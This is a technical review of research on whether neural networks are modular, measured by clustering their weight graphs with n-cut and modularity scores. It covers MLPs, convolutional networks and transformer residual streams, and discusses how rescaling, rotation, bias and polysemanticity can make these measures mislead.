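Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network can compute different things independently. To test this, they made two versions of a dataset in which each image is two images squeezed side by side. In the first version, both halves belong to the same class, which the network has to name. In the second, the halves are unrelated, and the network has to add their class numbers and give the last digit of the sum, so a 7 next to a 5 has the label 2. A network could solve the second task by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end.

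After pruning, networks trained to add two MNIST digits had an average n-cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for their shuffles. Networks trained on matching digits averaged 8.92, compared with 9.04 for their shuffles. On Fashion-MNIST, the gap between trained and shuffled networks was only slightly larger for the adding task, and the adding networks had the higher n-cut. The results fit the hypothesis on both datasets when n-cut is measured relative to the shuffles, but absolute n-cut fits it only on MNIST.

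The researchers also trained MLPs on a task with many shared sub-calculations, computing 512 polynomials in two variables. All the polynomials were built from the same eight terms, such as $x^2y^2$, and a constant, so a network can compute each term once and reuse it in many outputs. After pruning, these networks averaged 8.01, compared with 9.30 for their shuffled versions. This gap was wider than the one for MNIST or Fashion-MNIST with dropout.

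The researchers had also expected a network to develop separate regions for different kinds of input, so that a mixture of two datasets would lead to a lower n-cut than either dataset alone. In the 2020 experiments, mixing MNIST with CIFAR-10 did lead to a lower n-cut. Mixing MNIST with simple images of vertical lines gave an n-cut between those of the two datasets alone, and the same thing happened in 2021.

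### Convolutional networks

Small convolutional networks mostly failed the shuffle test. Filan and colleagues trained networks with three convolutional layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST under four kinds of regularisation, and none of the 40 pruned networks scored below all of its shuffled versions. Before pruning, all the networks with an L2 penalty passed, but most of the others failed. A larger VGG-type network, which is a plain stack of convolutional layers, passed reliably on CIFAR-10 only when they combined dropout with pruning. Standard training for such networks includes dropout but not pruning.

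The results were more consistent for six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Filan and colleagues compared each network with 100 shuffled versions, again using 12 clusters. They did not prune or regularise these networks themselves.

| ImageNet network | N-cut, trained | N-cut, shuffled (mean ± standard deviation) | Share leaving a cluster, trained and shuffled |
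|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.800 | 8.213 ± 0.019 | 65.0%, 68.4% |
| VGG-19 | 7.330 | 7.655 ± 0.043 | 61.1%, 63.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 65.8%, 70.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 52.7%, 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 34.4%, 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 24.2%, 24.5% |

All six networks were significantly more clusterable than their shuffles, with p-values of 0.01 or 0.02. ResNet-34 was more clusterable than its average shuffle by more than 50 standard deviations, yet the share of weight that leaves a cluster differed by only half a percentage point. The shuffles of a large network hardly vary, so even a tiny difference is significant.

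The low scores at the bottom of the table come almost entirely from the architecture and the sizes of the weights, since the shuffled networks score nearly as low. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's n-cut to its modular design. The three ResNets resemble a transformer more than the other networks do, because their skip connections add a layer's input to the output of a later layer.

### Training networks to be clusterable

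Filan and colleagues also tried to increase clusterability directly. Spectral clustering computes values of $\lambda$ that are small when the graph is easy to divide. The researchers worked out how each value changes when a weight changes, so they could add the second, third and fourth smallest values to the training loss. Because the calculation was slow, they used a small MLP with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and shrank the MNIST images to 7 by 7 pixels.

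In pruned networks, the penalty reduced the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, so the share of weight leaving a cluster fell from 59% to 46%. The share of networks that scored below all their shuffles rose from four in ten to seven in ten. Test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, which increased errors by more than half, though the researchers describe this as little loss. In unpruned networks, accuracy did not fall, but relative clusterability got worse.

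Another method took less compute and worked better. Before training, the researchers gave every hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, strengthened the weights between neurons with the same tag, and weakened the others. They then trained the network as usual. Pruned MNIST networks made this way had an average n-cut of 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffled versions, and a test accuracy of 98.3%, compared with 98.4% for ordinary networks. An MLP can be far more clusterable than ordinary training makes it, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers had assigned the groups at random, before the network learned anything. The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

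### Whether the clusters do distinct jobs

A cluster in the weight graph is useful to an analyst only if its neurons also do something together. The 2020 researchers first tested this on the Fashion-MNIST network they had divided into ten clusters. They split the clusters by layer, which gave 24 groups of neurons, and switched off one group at a time. This is called a lesion test, after the study of brain damage. They counted a group as important if it held at least 5% of its layer's neurons, if removing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and if this drop was larger than the drop from removing any of 100 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

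Nine of the 24 groups met all three conditions. The most important one contained about a quarter of the first hidden layer, and removing it lowered accuracy by 18.7 points. Removing random groups of that size lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average. Six of the other groups were too small to count, and five had a significant effect of less than one point. These results come from a single network, and the researchers warned that the work gave "almost no understanding" of what any module does.

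Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the check to several kinds of network. They used 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet, and again split each cluster by layer. They used two kinds of test to compare each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

The lesion tests measured how much accuracy the network lost without a given group of neurons, and whether it lost much more on some image classes than on others. For the feature-visualisation tests, the researchers used gradient descent to create an image that excites all the neurons in a group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite the whole group, the neurons probably respond to related features. The researchers also checked whether the network confidently assigned this image to one class,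 which would suggest that the group helps to recognise that class.

The paper does not give the share of clusters that passed. Instead, each group gets a percentile $p_i$ among its random counterparts, with low values for groups that look more specialised, and the researchers combine the percentiles of all $n$ groups into a Fisher statistic:

$$F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i.$$

If the clusters were no different from random groups, $F$ would be about 0.98. A group that beats all 19 random groups has a percentile of 0.025 and contributes 3.7 to the average, so a minority of unusual groups can raise $F$ considerably. A second number, the effect measure, describes the typical group, and is above 1 if it matters more, or responds more coherently, than the average random group. These are the results for clusters based on the weights of the whole network:

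| Network and training data | Loss of accuracy: $F$ | Loss of accuracy: effect | Visualisation score: $F$ | Visualisation score: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | not given | not given | 1.91 | 1.06 |
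| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | not given | not given |

The MLPs' score of 2.13 could arise if about 40% of the groups beat all 19 random groups and the rest were indistinguishable from random ones. The corresponding figure for ResNet-18 is about 16%. These percentages are only illustrations, because other mixtures of percentiles would produce the same scores. In the VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, some clusters were unusually important, but removing a typical cluster did only about half as much damage as removing a random group.

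Hod and colleagues also formed clusters from correlations between activations, and clustered layers separately as well as together. Clusters were significantly important in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and method, and had significantly high visualisation scores in 15. The two tests for specialisation in particular classes were significant in only two and four combinations. The clusters thus tend to respond to related features of images, but they generally do not specialise in one class, such as trousers or the digit 3.

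The clearest example of clusters dividing up a task comes from networks trained to add two digits placed side by side in an image. For each first-layer cluster, Hod and colleagues mapped which pixels its neurons' activity varied with. Almost every cluster favoured one half of the image, and so one of the two digits. Random groups of neurons showed this preference less.

In the workshop paper *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) combined the clustering and the functional tests. They conclude that image networks are "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The word "highly" is hard to reconcile with results that differ from those for shuffled weights by a few percentage points, and with typical clusters that are sometimes less important than random groups.

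### Two meanings of function

Hod and colleagues' mixed results raise the question of what it means for neurons to have the same function. Lange and colleagues studied this in 249 small MLPs trained on MNIST with different kinds and strengths of regularisation. They call similarity in how neurons respond to inputs upstream, and similarity in how neurons affect outputs downstream. One measure of each kind is

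$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij} = \left|\operatorname{cov}(h_i, h_j)\right|, \qquad S^{\text{down}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left|\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\partial^2 L_k}{\partial h_i\,\partial h_j}\right|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $L_k$ is the network's loss on image $k$ of $K$. The upstream measure is large if two neurons' activations move together or in opposite directions across images. The downstream measure is large if one neuron's effect on the loss depends strongly on the other's activation.

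Measures of the same kind produced broadly similar clusters, and training only slightly reduced the disagreement between upstream and downstream clusters. This fits Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters were coherent in the image features that excite them but rarely in the classes they help to recognise. An analyst therefore can't assume that neurons with similar inputs contribute to the same part of the output.

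Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons, but of the three kinds of regularisation they tried, it raised $Q$ the most. The number of clusters barely changed, but the neurons within each cluster became near-copies of one another, presumably because a copy could then replace a neuron that dropout switched off. Lange and colleagues suggest that this may also be why dropout lowers the n-cut of the weight graph. If so, the networks with the best scores in the clustering experiments may have scored well partly because they contained duplicated neurons.

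Duplication could also affect the lesion tests, because removing a random group usually leaves copies of each neuron, while removing a cluster may remove all the copies together. Hod and colleagues gave two reasons for doubting that this explains everything. First, clusters based on activations should capture duplicates more readily than clusters based on weights, but they did not score reliably higher. Second, VGG networks trained without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer duplicates, still had unusually important clusters under three of the four clustering methods. However, the paper prints identical figures for the importance and visualisation tests on those networks, so one set is presumably a copying error, which weakens the second reason.

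### From wiring to specialisation

Béna and Goodman's experiment with two linked halves gives a more direct reason to be cautious about inferring function from connections. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021), they stress that specialisation increases with structural modularity on all three of their measures, but moderate modularity was not enough to produce specialised parts. They therefore advise designers who want such parts to make the connections between them extremely sparse or, perhaps better, to use other methods. They see a similar difficulty for connectomics, the mapping of connections in brains, to the extent that it infers function from wiring.

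A rough comparison suggests that ordinary MLPs are far from that extreme. If the four clusters of a pruned MNIST network with dropout had equal volumes, its n-cut of 1.84 would correspond to a $Q$ of 0.29, or 39% of the maximum for four clusters. Béna and Goodman's networks showed little or no specialisation at 70% of their maximum $Q$. The $Q$ needed for specialisation may differ for other networks and tasks, and Hod and colleagues did find some specialised clusters at modest levels of clusterability. They had to test for specialisation directly, because it can't be inferred from the n-cut alone.

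Apart from the MLPs that computed polynomials, all the trained networks in these clustering studies classify images, and Filan and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold in other domains. The evidence suggests that strong weights in image classifiers have a weak but statistically detectable tendency to fall within clusters, and that some of these clusters respond to related features. This does not justify treating the clusters as parts that an analyst could understand separately, because in most of the MLPs around half or more of a cluster's edge weight connects it to the rest of the network.

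## Why the weight graph can mislead even for an MLP

The n-cut and Q both treat the absolute weight between two neurons as a measure of how much one passes on to the other. If that premise fails, the number of edges leaving a cluster may greatly understate or overstate how much the cluster depends on the rest of the network. Small MLPs in which it fails are easy to construct. Most of the examples below change the six-neuron network, which has weights of 1 along tracks A and B, weights of 0.1 between them, and an n-cut of 0.18 for the two tracks.

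### Signals that cancel

A neuron adds up its weighted inputs with their signs, but the graph adds up absolute values. Suppose we replace $a_2$ with two identical copies, each with the same incoming weights as the original and half its outgoing weights. The network computes the same function as before, and the tracks have an n-cut of 0.19. We then add 1 to the weight from one copy to $b_3$ and subtract 1 from the weight from the other copy to $b_3$. The copies always have the same activation, so the two changes cancel and the outputs stay the same. But the graph now has two strong edges between the tracks, and their n-cut is 0.66.

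If the two neurons are not exact copies but both respond to the same feature, opposite weights cancel the shared part of their outputs and leave only the rest.

Adding absolute weights also overstates the effect of many weak connections. Suppose 100 neurons have uncorrelated activations with a standard deviation of 1, and each connects to the same neuron with a weight of 0.1. Their edges have a total strength of 10 in the graph, but their summed input to that neuron has a standard deviation of only 1. A single edge of strength 10 from one such neuron would produce an input with a standard deviation of 10.

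In trained networks, neurons with similar functions can form groups, and Lange and colleagues found that dropout made these groups much more distinct. Signals from two neurons in such a group could partly cancel. But dropout probably discourages this, because when it switches off one neuron, nothing cancels the other's signal. Filan and colleagues discard the signs of the weights before clustering, so we can't tell from their experiments how often cancellation happens.

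### Neurons that never switch on

If the inputs to the six-neuron network lie between 0 and 1, the weighted sum that reaches $a_2$ is at most 1.1. Adding a bias of −2 makes the sum negative for every input, so the ReLU always outputs zero. The output neuron $a_3$ then depends only on $b_2$, through a weight of 0.1. The bias doesn't change the graph, so clustering still places $a_3$ in track A because of its strong edge to $a_2$. Filan and colleagues leave out neurons whose weights have all been pruned, but this does not remove neurons that always output zero because of their bias.

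Less extreme biases matter too, because they determine how often a neuron is active. A neuron that responds to one image in a hundred can have the same edges as one that responds to half of them. An input pixel that is black in every image contributes nothing to the next layer, however large its weights are.

Some evidence suggests that biases affect whether modules form. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks with three hidden layers learned a task made up of four independent nonlinear functions. When each neuron had noise that grew with its activation, the networks developed modular connections. The paper concludes that the nonlinearity and the bias, neither of which the weight graph includes, are probably essential for this.

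### Rescaling a neuron without changing the function

For any positive $\alpha$, $\operatorname{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha \operatorname{ReLU}(z)$, so we can multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$ without changing what the network computes, as *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out. We can do this separately for every hidden neuron, so each function a ReLU network computes has infinitely many weight graphs.

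If we apply a factor of 10 to $a_2$, its incoming weights become 10 and 1, and its outgoing weights become 0.1 and 0.01. The four edges between the tracks now have strengths of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01, which add up to 1.21. The volume of track A is 21.41 and that of track B is 5.21, so

$$\text{n-cut}(\text{tracks}) = \frac{1.21}{21.41} + \frac{1.21}{5.21} \approx 0.29.$$

The tracks are also no longer the best partition. The edges from $a_3$ to $a_2$ and to $b_2$ both have a strength of 0.1, so moving $a_3$ to the other cluster leaves the total between the clusters at 1.21. But it makes the volumes slightly more equal:

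$$\text{n-cut}(\{a_1,a_2\},\{b_1,b_2,a_3,b_3\}) = \frac{1.21}{21.21} + \frac{1.21}{5.41} \approx 0.28.$$

No other division into two clusters scores lower. With a factor of 100, the tracks score 0.77, while the best division scores 0.34 and puts both inputs in one cluster with $a_2$ and both outputs in the other with $b_2$. The network still computes its original function.

Rescaling can also produce clusters where there are none. If all eight weights are 1, every division into two clusters has an n-cut of at least 1. If we multiply the incoming weights of $a_2$ by 10 and divide those of $b_2$ by 10, adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate, the n-cut falls to 0.02 for the division that again puts both inputs and $a_2$ in one cluster, and $b_2$ and both outputs in the other. But the two hidden neurons respond to the same inputs in the same way and contribute equally to both outputs, as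 they did before the rescaling.

Comparing a network with its shuffled versions does not solve this problem. Shuffling controls for the sizes of the weights in each layer, but it destroys the concentration of large weights at particular neurons that rescaling creates. In a much wider network with equal weights, the same kind of rescaling would still give an n-cut of 0.02, while the shuffled versions would score close to 1. The network would easily pass the test of relative clusterability despite having no modular structure.

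Filan and colleagues recognised the problem when they trained networks to be clusterable. A graph with many weights near zero is easier to divide, so they expected their training penalty to encourage rescaling, which would not make the networks "more modular in any real sense". They therefore rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that its incoming weights and bias together had an L2 norm of $\sqrt{2}$. With this normalisation, the tracks in the six-neuron network have an n-cut of 0.18, whatever factor we used to rescale $a_2$.

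They used this correction only with the penalty, so the other n-cuts in their paper are computed from the raw weights. The correction also makes silent neurons look more important, because it includes the bias in the norm. If $a_2$ has a bias of −10, normalising it raises its outgoing weights from 1 and 0.1 to about 7.1 and 0.71, although the neuron never activates. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* instead scales each neuron's incoming weights to a norm of 1 before clustering.

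Training does not produce scales as contrived as those in these examples, but the scales it reaches depend partly on the initial weights. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that rescaling a neuron changes how fast its incoming and outgoing weights learn relative to each other. Two networks that initially compute the same function can therefore train differently if their neurons are scaled differently.

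The same symmetry is a problem for measures of how broad a region of good weights surrounds a trained network, because rescaling can change the measured breadth without changing the network's function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) credits Dinh and colleagues with showing in 2017 that this undermined such measures, and says its own measure should be unaffected by rescaling. The n-cut of the raw weights does not meet that requirement, because rescaling can change it.

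### Neurons that serve several functions

The graph's nodes may be a problem as well as its edges, because many neurons are polysemantic. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both. If such a neuron helps with two unrelated sub-tasks, clustering has to place it with one of them, and its connections to the other then make the partition score as less modular.

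Allowing clusters to overlap would help if sub-tasks shared only a few neurons, but not if each sub-task used a different combination of the same neurons. The idea that networks might represent things in this distributed way goes back to work by Hinton in 1981, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

An experiment with recurrent networks, which feed their own state back in at each time step, shows how much the choice of parts can matter. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained networks on 11 simple cognitive tasks and looked for parts that served one task but not another. The two tasks they compared were responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger.

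They tried dividing the neurons into sets, and also dividing the space of activations into subspaces, each made of particular combinations of neurons. They then switched off each part and checked whether the network lost only the corresponding task. The table gives their score for this separation, which is higher when the damage is more selective. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off in both directions.

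| How the parts were defined | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotating the axes | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a more general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A method that searches only for groups of neurons would find no separate parts for these tasks in the tanh networks. A more careful search for the best sets of neurons raised their score only to 0.08. The softplus result is more encouraging for the weight graph, because the clustering studies used ReLU networks, and ReLU is much closer to softplus than to tanh.

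These networks were not MLPs, and Saha and colleagues already knew which two tasks they wanted to separate. They trained the subspaces to carry the information each task needed, whereas the weight graph is supposed to help researchers find modules whose functions they don't already know. Still, the result is good evidence that a network can have separable functions without specialised neurons. Researchers at least have a reason to start with neurons in an MLP, since its nonlinearity acts on each one separately, but they have no such reason to start with the individual dimensions of a transformer's residual stream.

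### How many clusters to look for

Even if the nodes and edges are right, we still have to choose a number of clusters for the n-cut. *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, illustrates the difficulty with a deck of 52 playing cards. Each card is a node, and an edge joins two cards if they have the same suit or the same value. Every card has 12 edges to others of its suit and 3 to others of its value. The deck seems to divide naturally into either 4 suits or 13 values.

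| Division of the deck | Clusters | n-cut | n-cut divided by clusters | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two suits in each half | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| By suit | 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| By value | 13 | 10.40 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The post gives 0.2 for the division by suit, but that is the average per cluster, while its other figures are sums over all clusters. Its conclusion holds either way, because the undivided deck always scores 0, so you can't find the best number of clusters by looking for the lowest n-cut. A comment under the post suggests dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters, which makes the numbers easier to compare, but the undivided deck still scores lowest.

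The post proposes calling a number of clusters natural if exactly one partition achieves the lowest n-cut for that number. By this rule 4 is natural, but 2 is not, because there are three equally good ways to put two suits in each half. The post also lists 13 as natural, but this is a mistake, because keeping three suits whole and splitting the fourth into ten groups gives 13 clusters that also score exactly 10.4. The rule therefore misses the division by value it was meant to find. It also does not carry over easily to trained networks, as the post acknowledges, because weights that vary continuously almost never produce exact ties.

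Q is higher for the suits in this example, and it can be used on its own to choose the number of clusters. But *A Tutorial in Connectome Analysis* (2011) warns that it has limited resolution and a bias towards certain cluster sizes. *Neural Sculpting* (2023), which uses pruning and clustering to recover a task's structure from a trained network, reports a related failure. Layers that should be clustered in opposite ways can have very similar graphs, which may also resemble shuffled graphs, and the paper's modularity metric often fails to tell them apart. In a densely connected network, the metric is 0 for every number of clusters.

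Filan and colleagues compare each network's n-cut with those of shuffled versions divided into the same number of clusters, so they avoid comparing n-cuts across different numbers of clusters. But whether a network counts as modular still depends on the number chosen, as their failed tests with two clusters show.

### Correlations instead of weights

An obvious alternative to using weights as edges is to measure how neurons activate. Hod and colleagues built a second graph for each network, in which the strength of the edge between two neurons is the squared Spearman correlation between their activations across a set of images. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it does not assume a linear relationship. This graph can join any two neurons, whether or not there is a weight between them.

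Rescaling does not affect a graph built from correlations, because multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 leaves its correlations unchanged. Such a graph could also leave silent neurons without edges, since an output that never varies does not correlate with anything. But Hod and colleagues used the values before the ReLU, reasoning that how negative a value is may carry information. A neuron whose bias keeps it permanently off can therefore still have strong edges in their graph.

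Correlations also introduce the opposite error by connecting neurons that do not affect each other. Suppose a network counts the ducks and the shadows in photographs, using two tracks of three neurons with no connections between them. Many of the shadows belong to ducks, so the two counts are correlated. If the correlation between neurons is 1 within a track and 0.8 between tracks, the edges have strengths of 1 and 0.64. The n-cut of the two tracks is then 0.98, not far below the 1.2 it would be if all the edges were equal. If ducks and shadows appeared independently in the photographs, the n-cut of the same network would be 0.

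Correlated data can also reduce a network's actual modularity. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman varied how often the two halves of their network received the same digit. When the digits were strongly related, the halves did not specialise, because knowing one digit already revealed a lot about the other. A high correlation between two parts may therefore mean that they have not specialised, or only that their inputs are related. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to change the activations in one part and see whether the other responds, which it would not in the duck network.

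### Whether a flawed measure can still be useful

These counterexamples are all artificial. They show that the weight graph can mislead, but it may still be informative about trained networks. The best evidence for this comes from Hod and colleagues, who found that weight-based clusters were more often important to a network's accuracy than random groups of neurons from the same layers. We would not expect this if the weights carried no information about function.

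That is a reason to use the weight graph to find groups of neurons worth examining, as Hod and colleagues recommend, but a much weaker reason to trust the n-cut as a measure of a network's modularity. Trained networks and their shuffled versions often differ by only a few percentage points in the share of weight that leaves a cluster, and uneven scaling between neurons could plausibly produce a difference of that size. Repeating the original experiments with normalised weights would be a simple way to check this.

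### Which faults do not depend on the architecture

Cancellation can occur in any network that adds signed signals, as a transformer does in its MLP blocks and residual stream. Any neuron with a bias can be inactive even when its weights are large. The problem of choosing the number of clusters is not specific to neural networks, since it arises even for a deck of cards. Related inputs can produce misleading correlations in any model that processes data. Polysemantic neurons are not limited to MLPs either, and Sharkey and colleagues cite reports of them in both artificial and biological networks.

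Rescaling works only with a nonlinearity such as ReLU, for which multiplying the input by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor. The MLP blocks of OPT-125M use ReLU, so each of their 36,864 neurons can be rescaled this way. A weight graph of those neurons would therefore have every fault described here, even if it left out the residual stream and attention.

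## The obstacle of the residual stream

In an MLP, learned weights connect neurons directly, but in a transformer no weight connects neurons in different blocks. Instead, each MLP neuron in OPT-125M reads from the residual stream through 768 weights and writes back to it through another 768. One way to build a weight graph is to treat the stream's 768 coordinates as nodes, but the graph then depends on a choice of axes that does not affect what the model computes. Leaving out the stream and connecting neurons directly removes this dependence, but nearly every neuron is then connected to every other.

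### Stream coordinates as nodes

Suppose a stream has two dimensions and a block has two neurons. One neuron reads the first coordinate and writes back to it, both with a weight of 1. The other does the same with the second coordinate. The graph's six nodes are the two coordinates before the block, the two neurons, and the two coordinates after it. If we leave out the skip connection for now, the nodes form two tracks with no edges between them, so their n-cut is 0.

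Now rotate the stream by 45 degrees. If $R$ is the rotation matrix, we replace every stream vector $x$ with $Rx$, every matrix $W_1$ that reads from the stream with $W_1R^\top$, and every matrix $W_2$ that writes to it with $RW_2$. Each neuron receives the same input as before, because

$$(W_1R^\top)(Rx) = W_1x.$$

The block's output is the old output, rotated. If we also rotate the embeddings at the start and undo the rotation in the final matrix, the model gives every possible next token exactly the same score. But the weights of 1 and 0 have all become 0.71 or −0.71, so the graph now has eight edges of equal strength. Four of them run between the tracks, and each track has a volume of 8 × 0.71, which gives

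$$\text{n-cut} = 2 \times \frac{4 \times 0.71}{8 \times 0.71} = 1.$$

That is the chance level for two clusters, and no other division into two scores lower. Yet the neurons still work on separate signals.

The skip connection carries each coordinate past the block unchanged, so we could add an edge of strength 1 from each coordinate to its later copy. A rotation doesn't change these edges. With them added, the rotated tracks score 0.74 instead of 1, and the original tracks still score 0.

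The hidden neurons of an MLP do not have this problem, because ReLU acts on each of them separately. If two neurons have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU turns them into 1 and 0, and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives 0.71 and 0.71. Rotating first gives 1.41 and 0, which ReLU does not change. The results differ, so a rotation of the neurons changes the function. The same is true of the neurons inside each MLP block of a transformer, but not of the stream between the blocks, because blocks only add to it and read it through full matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe the stream as having no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture does not treat its axes differently from any other directions.

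The effect is larger in 768 dimensions than in two. After a random rotation, a neuron that had read a single coordinate with a weight of 1 would read all 768 with an average absolute weight of about 0.029, so its one edge of strength 1 would become 768 edges with a total strength of about 22. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, whereas ReLU rescaling has one per neuron, or 36,864 in OPT-125M.

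### What normalisation allows

The argument so far leaves out the normalisation step before each block. Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could replace the rotation, as long as the reading matrices undid it. Normalisation depends on the length of the stream vector, so it rules out transformations that stretch some directions more than others, but it still allows rotations because they preserve length.

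Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The root mean square depends only on the vector's length, which rotation preserves, so dividing before or after a rotation gives the same result. The learned factors scale the axes differently, so we merge them into the next weight matrix before rotating.

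OPT-125M uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. This singles out one direction in the stream, the one in which all 768 entries are equal. Ashkboos, Croci and colleagues (2024) remove this exception in *SliceGPT* by moving the subtraction into the embeddings and the matrices that write to the stream. The stream vector then always has a mean of zero, so LayerNorm becomes RMSNorm. They use the term "computational invariance" for the resulting freedom to rotate the stream.

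*SliceGPT* also uses the invariance in practice. The method rotates the stream so that its first axes carry most of the variation in the activations, then deletes the last axes. Ashkboos and colleagues report removing up to a quarter of the parameters of OPT-66B, a larger relative of OPT-125M, while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks for which it saw no examples. The new axes were evidently at least as useful as the original ones for this purpose.

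### Choosing the axes

An analyst could remove the ambiguity by fixing a standard set of axes, much as Filan and colleagues fixed the scale of each neuron in their training experiments. The principal components that *SliceGPT* uses are an obvious choice, since they are unique, apart from signs, unless two directions have the same variance. But computing them requires running the model on text, so the graph would no longer depend on the weights alone. Directions with high variance also need not correspond to separate functions. If two modules each used one dimension, with equal variance, the principal components would be undetermined, as in the two-neuron example.

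Another option is to search for the rotation that gives the lowest n-cut. In the example, this would recover the original axes and the correct score of 0. In a real model, it would work if each module read from and wrote to its own part of the stream, at right angles to the parts that other modules use. With 12 modules of equal size in OPT-125M, each would have 64 dimensions. If modules share directions, no rotation separates them completely. The search also covers so many rotations that it would probably find a fairly low score even in a random network, so a fair comparison would have to run the same search on every network.

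The axes need not be the same throughout the model either. In a LessWrong post, the researcher Nina describes the stream as a global state on which each block or head operates, and proposes finding a separate basis of the stream for each of them. One way to do this is to approximate a block by a linear map and keep only the few directions that account for most of what it reads and writes. This could describe a single block well. But if neighbouring blocks use different axes, the skip connection between them changes from 768 simple edges to a 768 by 768 matrix that converts one set of axes into the other. The connection then has up to 589,824 edges, whose strengths depend on the bases we chose.

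### Connecting neurons directly

The alternative is to leave the stream's coordinates out of the graph. Suppose neuron $j$ in one MLP block writes the vector $w^{\text{out}}_j$ to the stream, and neuron $i$ in a later block reads the stream through the vector $w^{\text{in}}_i$. Elhage and colleagues multiply the two matrices concerned to get what they call virtual weights:

$$V_{ij} = w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot w^{\text{out}}_j, \qquad V^{(m,l)} = W_1^{(m)}W_2^{(l)}.$$

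Here $l$ is the earlier block and $m$ is the later one. A virtual weight is the direct effect of the earlier neuron's activation on the later neuron's weighted sum, apart from the division that normalisation applies at each token.

Rotation does not change virtual weights, because $W_1R^\top RW_2 = W_1W_2$. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron writes to (1, 0), and the virtual weight from it to a neuron in the next block that reads the same axis is 1. After the rotation, both vectors are (0.71, 0.71), and their dot product is still 1. For a neuron that reads the other axis, the virtual weight is 0 before and after the rotation. ReLU rescaling changes virtual weights. Scaling all the reading and writing vectors to unit length removes that dependence, but it also discards information about which neurons have strong effects.

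For whole heads, Elhage and colleagues use a composition score, which measures how far the output of one head lies in directions that a later head reads. If $B$ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes and $A$ is a matrix through which the later head reads, the score is

$$C(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB\rVert_F}{\lVert A\rVert_F\,\lVert B\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two randomly oriented matrices in OPT-125M, the score would be about 0.036. If both heads used the same 64 dimensions, all with equal strength, it would be 0.125. The score therefore needs a baseline, as the n-cut does, since even an ideal match between two heads can give a number that looks small.

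These measures solve the problem of the axes, but the graph they produce is much less sparse than an MLP's. The stream is a sum, so whatever one block adds is available to every later block. Li and Subramani (2026) describe this view in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, writing that the output of any component can influence any downstream component. OPT-125M has 156 components if we count its 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Of the 12,090 possible pairs, 11,298 (93%) are directly connected, and the rest are pairs of heads in the same block.

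For the MLP neurons alone, there are 66 pairs of blocks and 3,072² edges for each pair:

$$66 \times 3{,}072^2 \approx 623 \text{ million}.$$

If each block connected only to the next, as in an MLP, there would be 11 × 3,072², or about 104 million, virtual weights. The 623 million virtual weights are computed from only 57 million learned weights, so they are far from independent.

Virtual weights depend on one another, which undermines the usual comparison with shuffled networks. A matrix of virtual weights between two blocks is 3,072 by 3,072, but its rank is at most 768 because all its connections pass through a stream of that width. Shuffling its entries would almost certainly raise the rank above 768, giving a matrix that no transformer of that width could produce. Shuffling the learned matrices before multiplying them avoids this, but the result then depends on the axes used to write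 those matrices.

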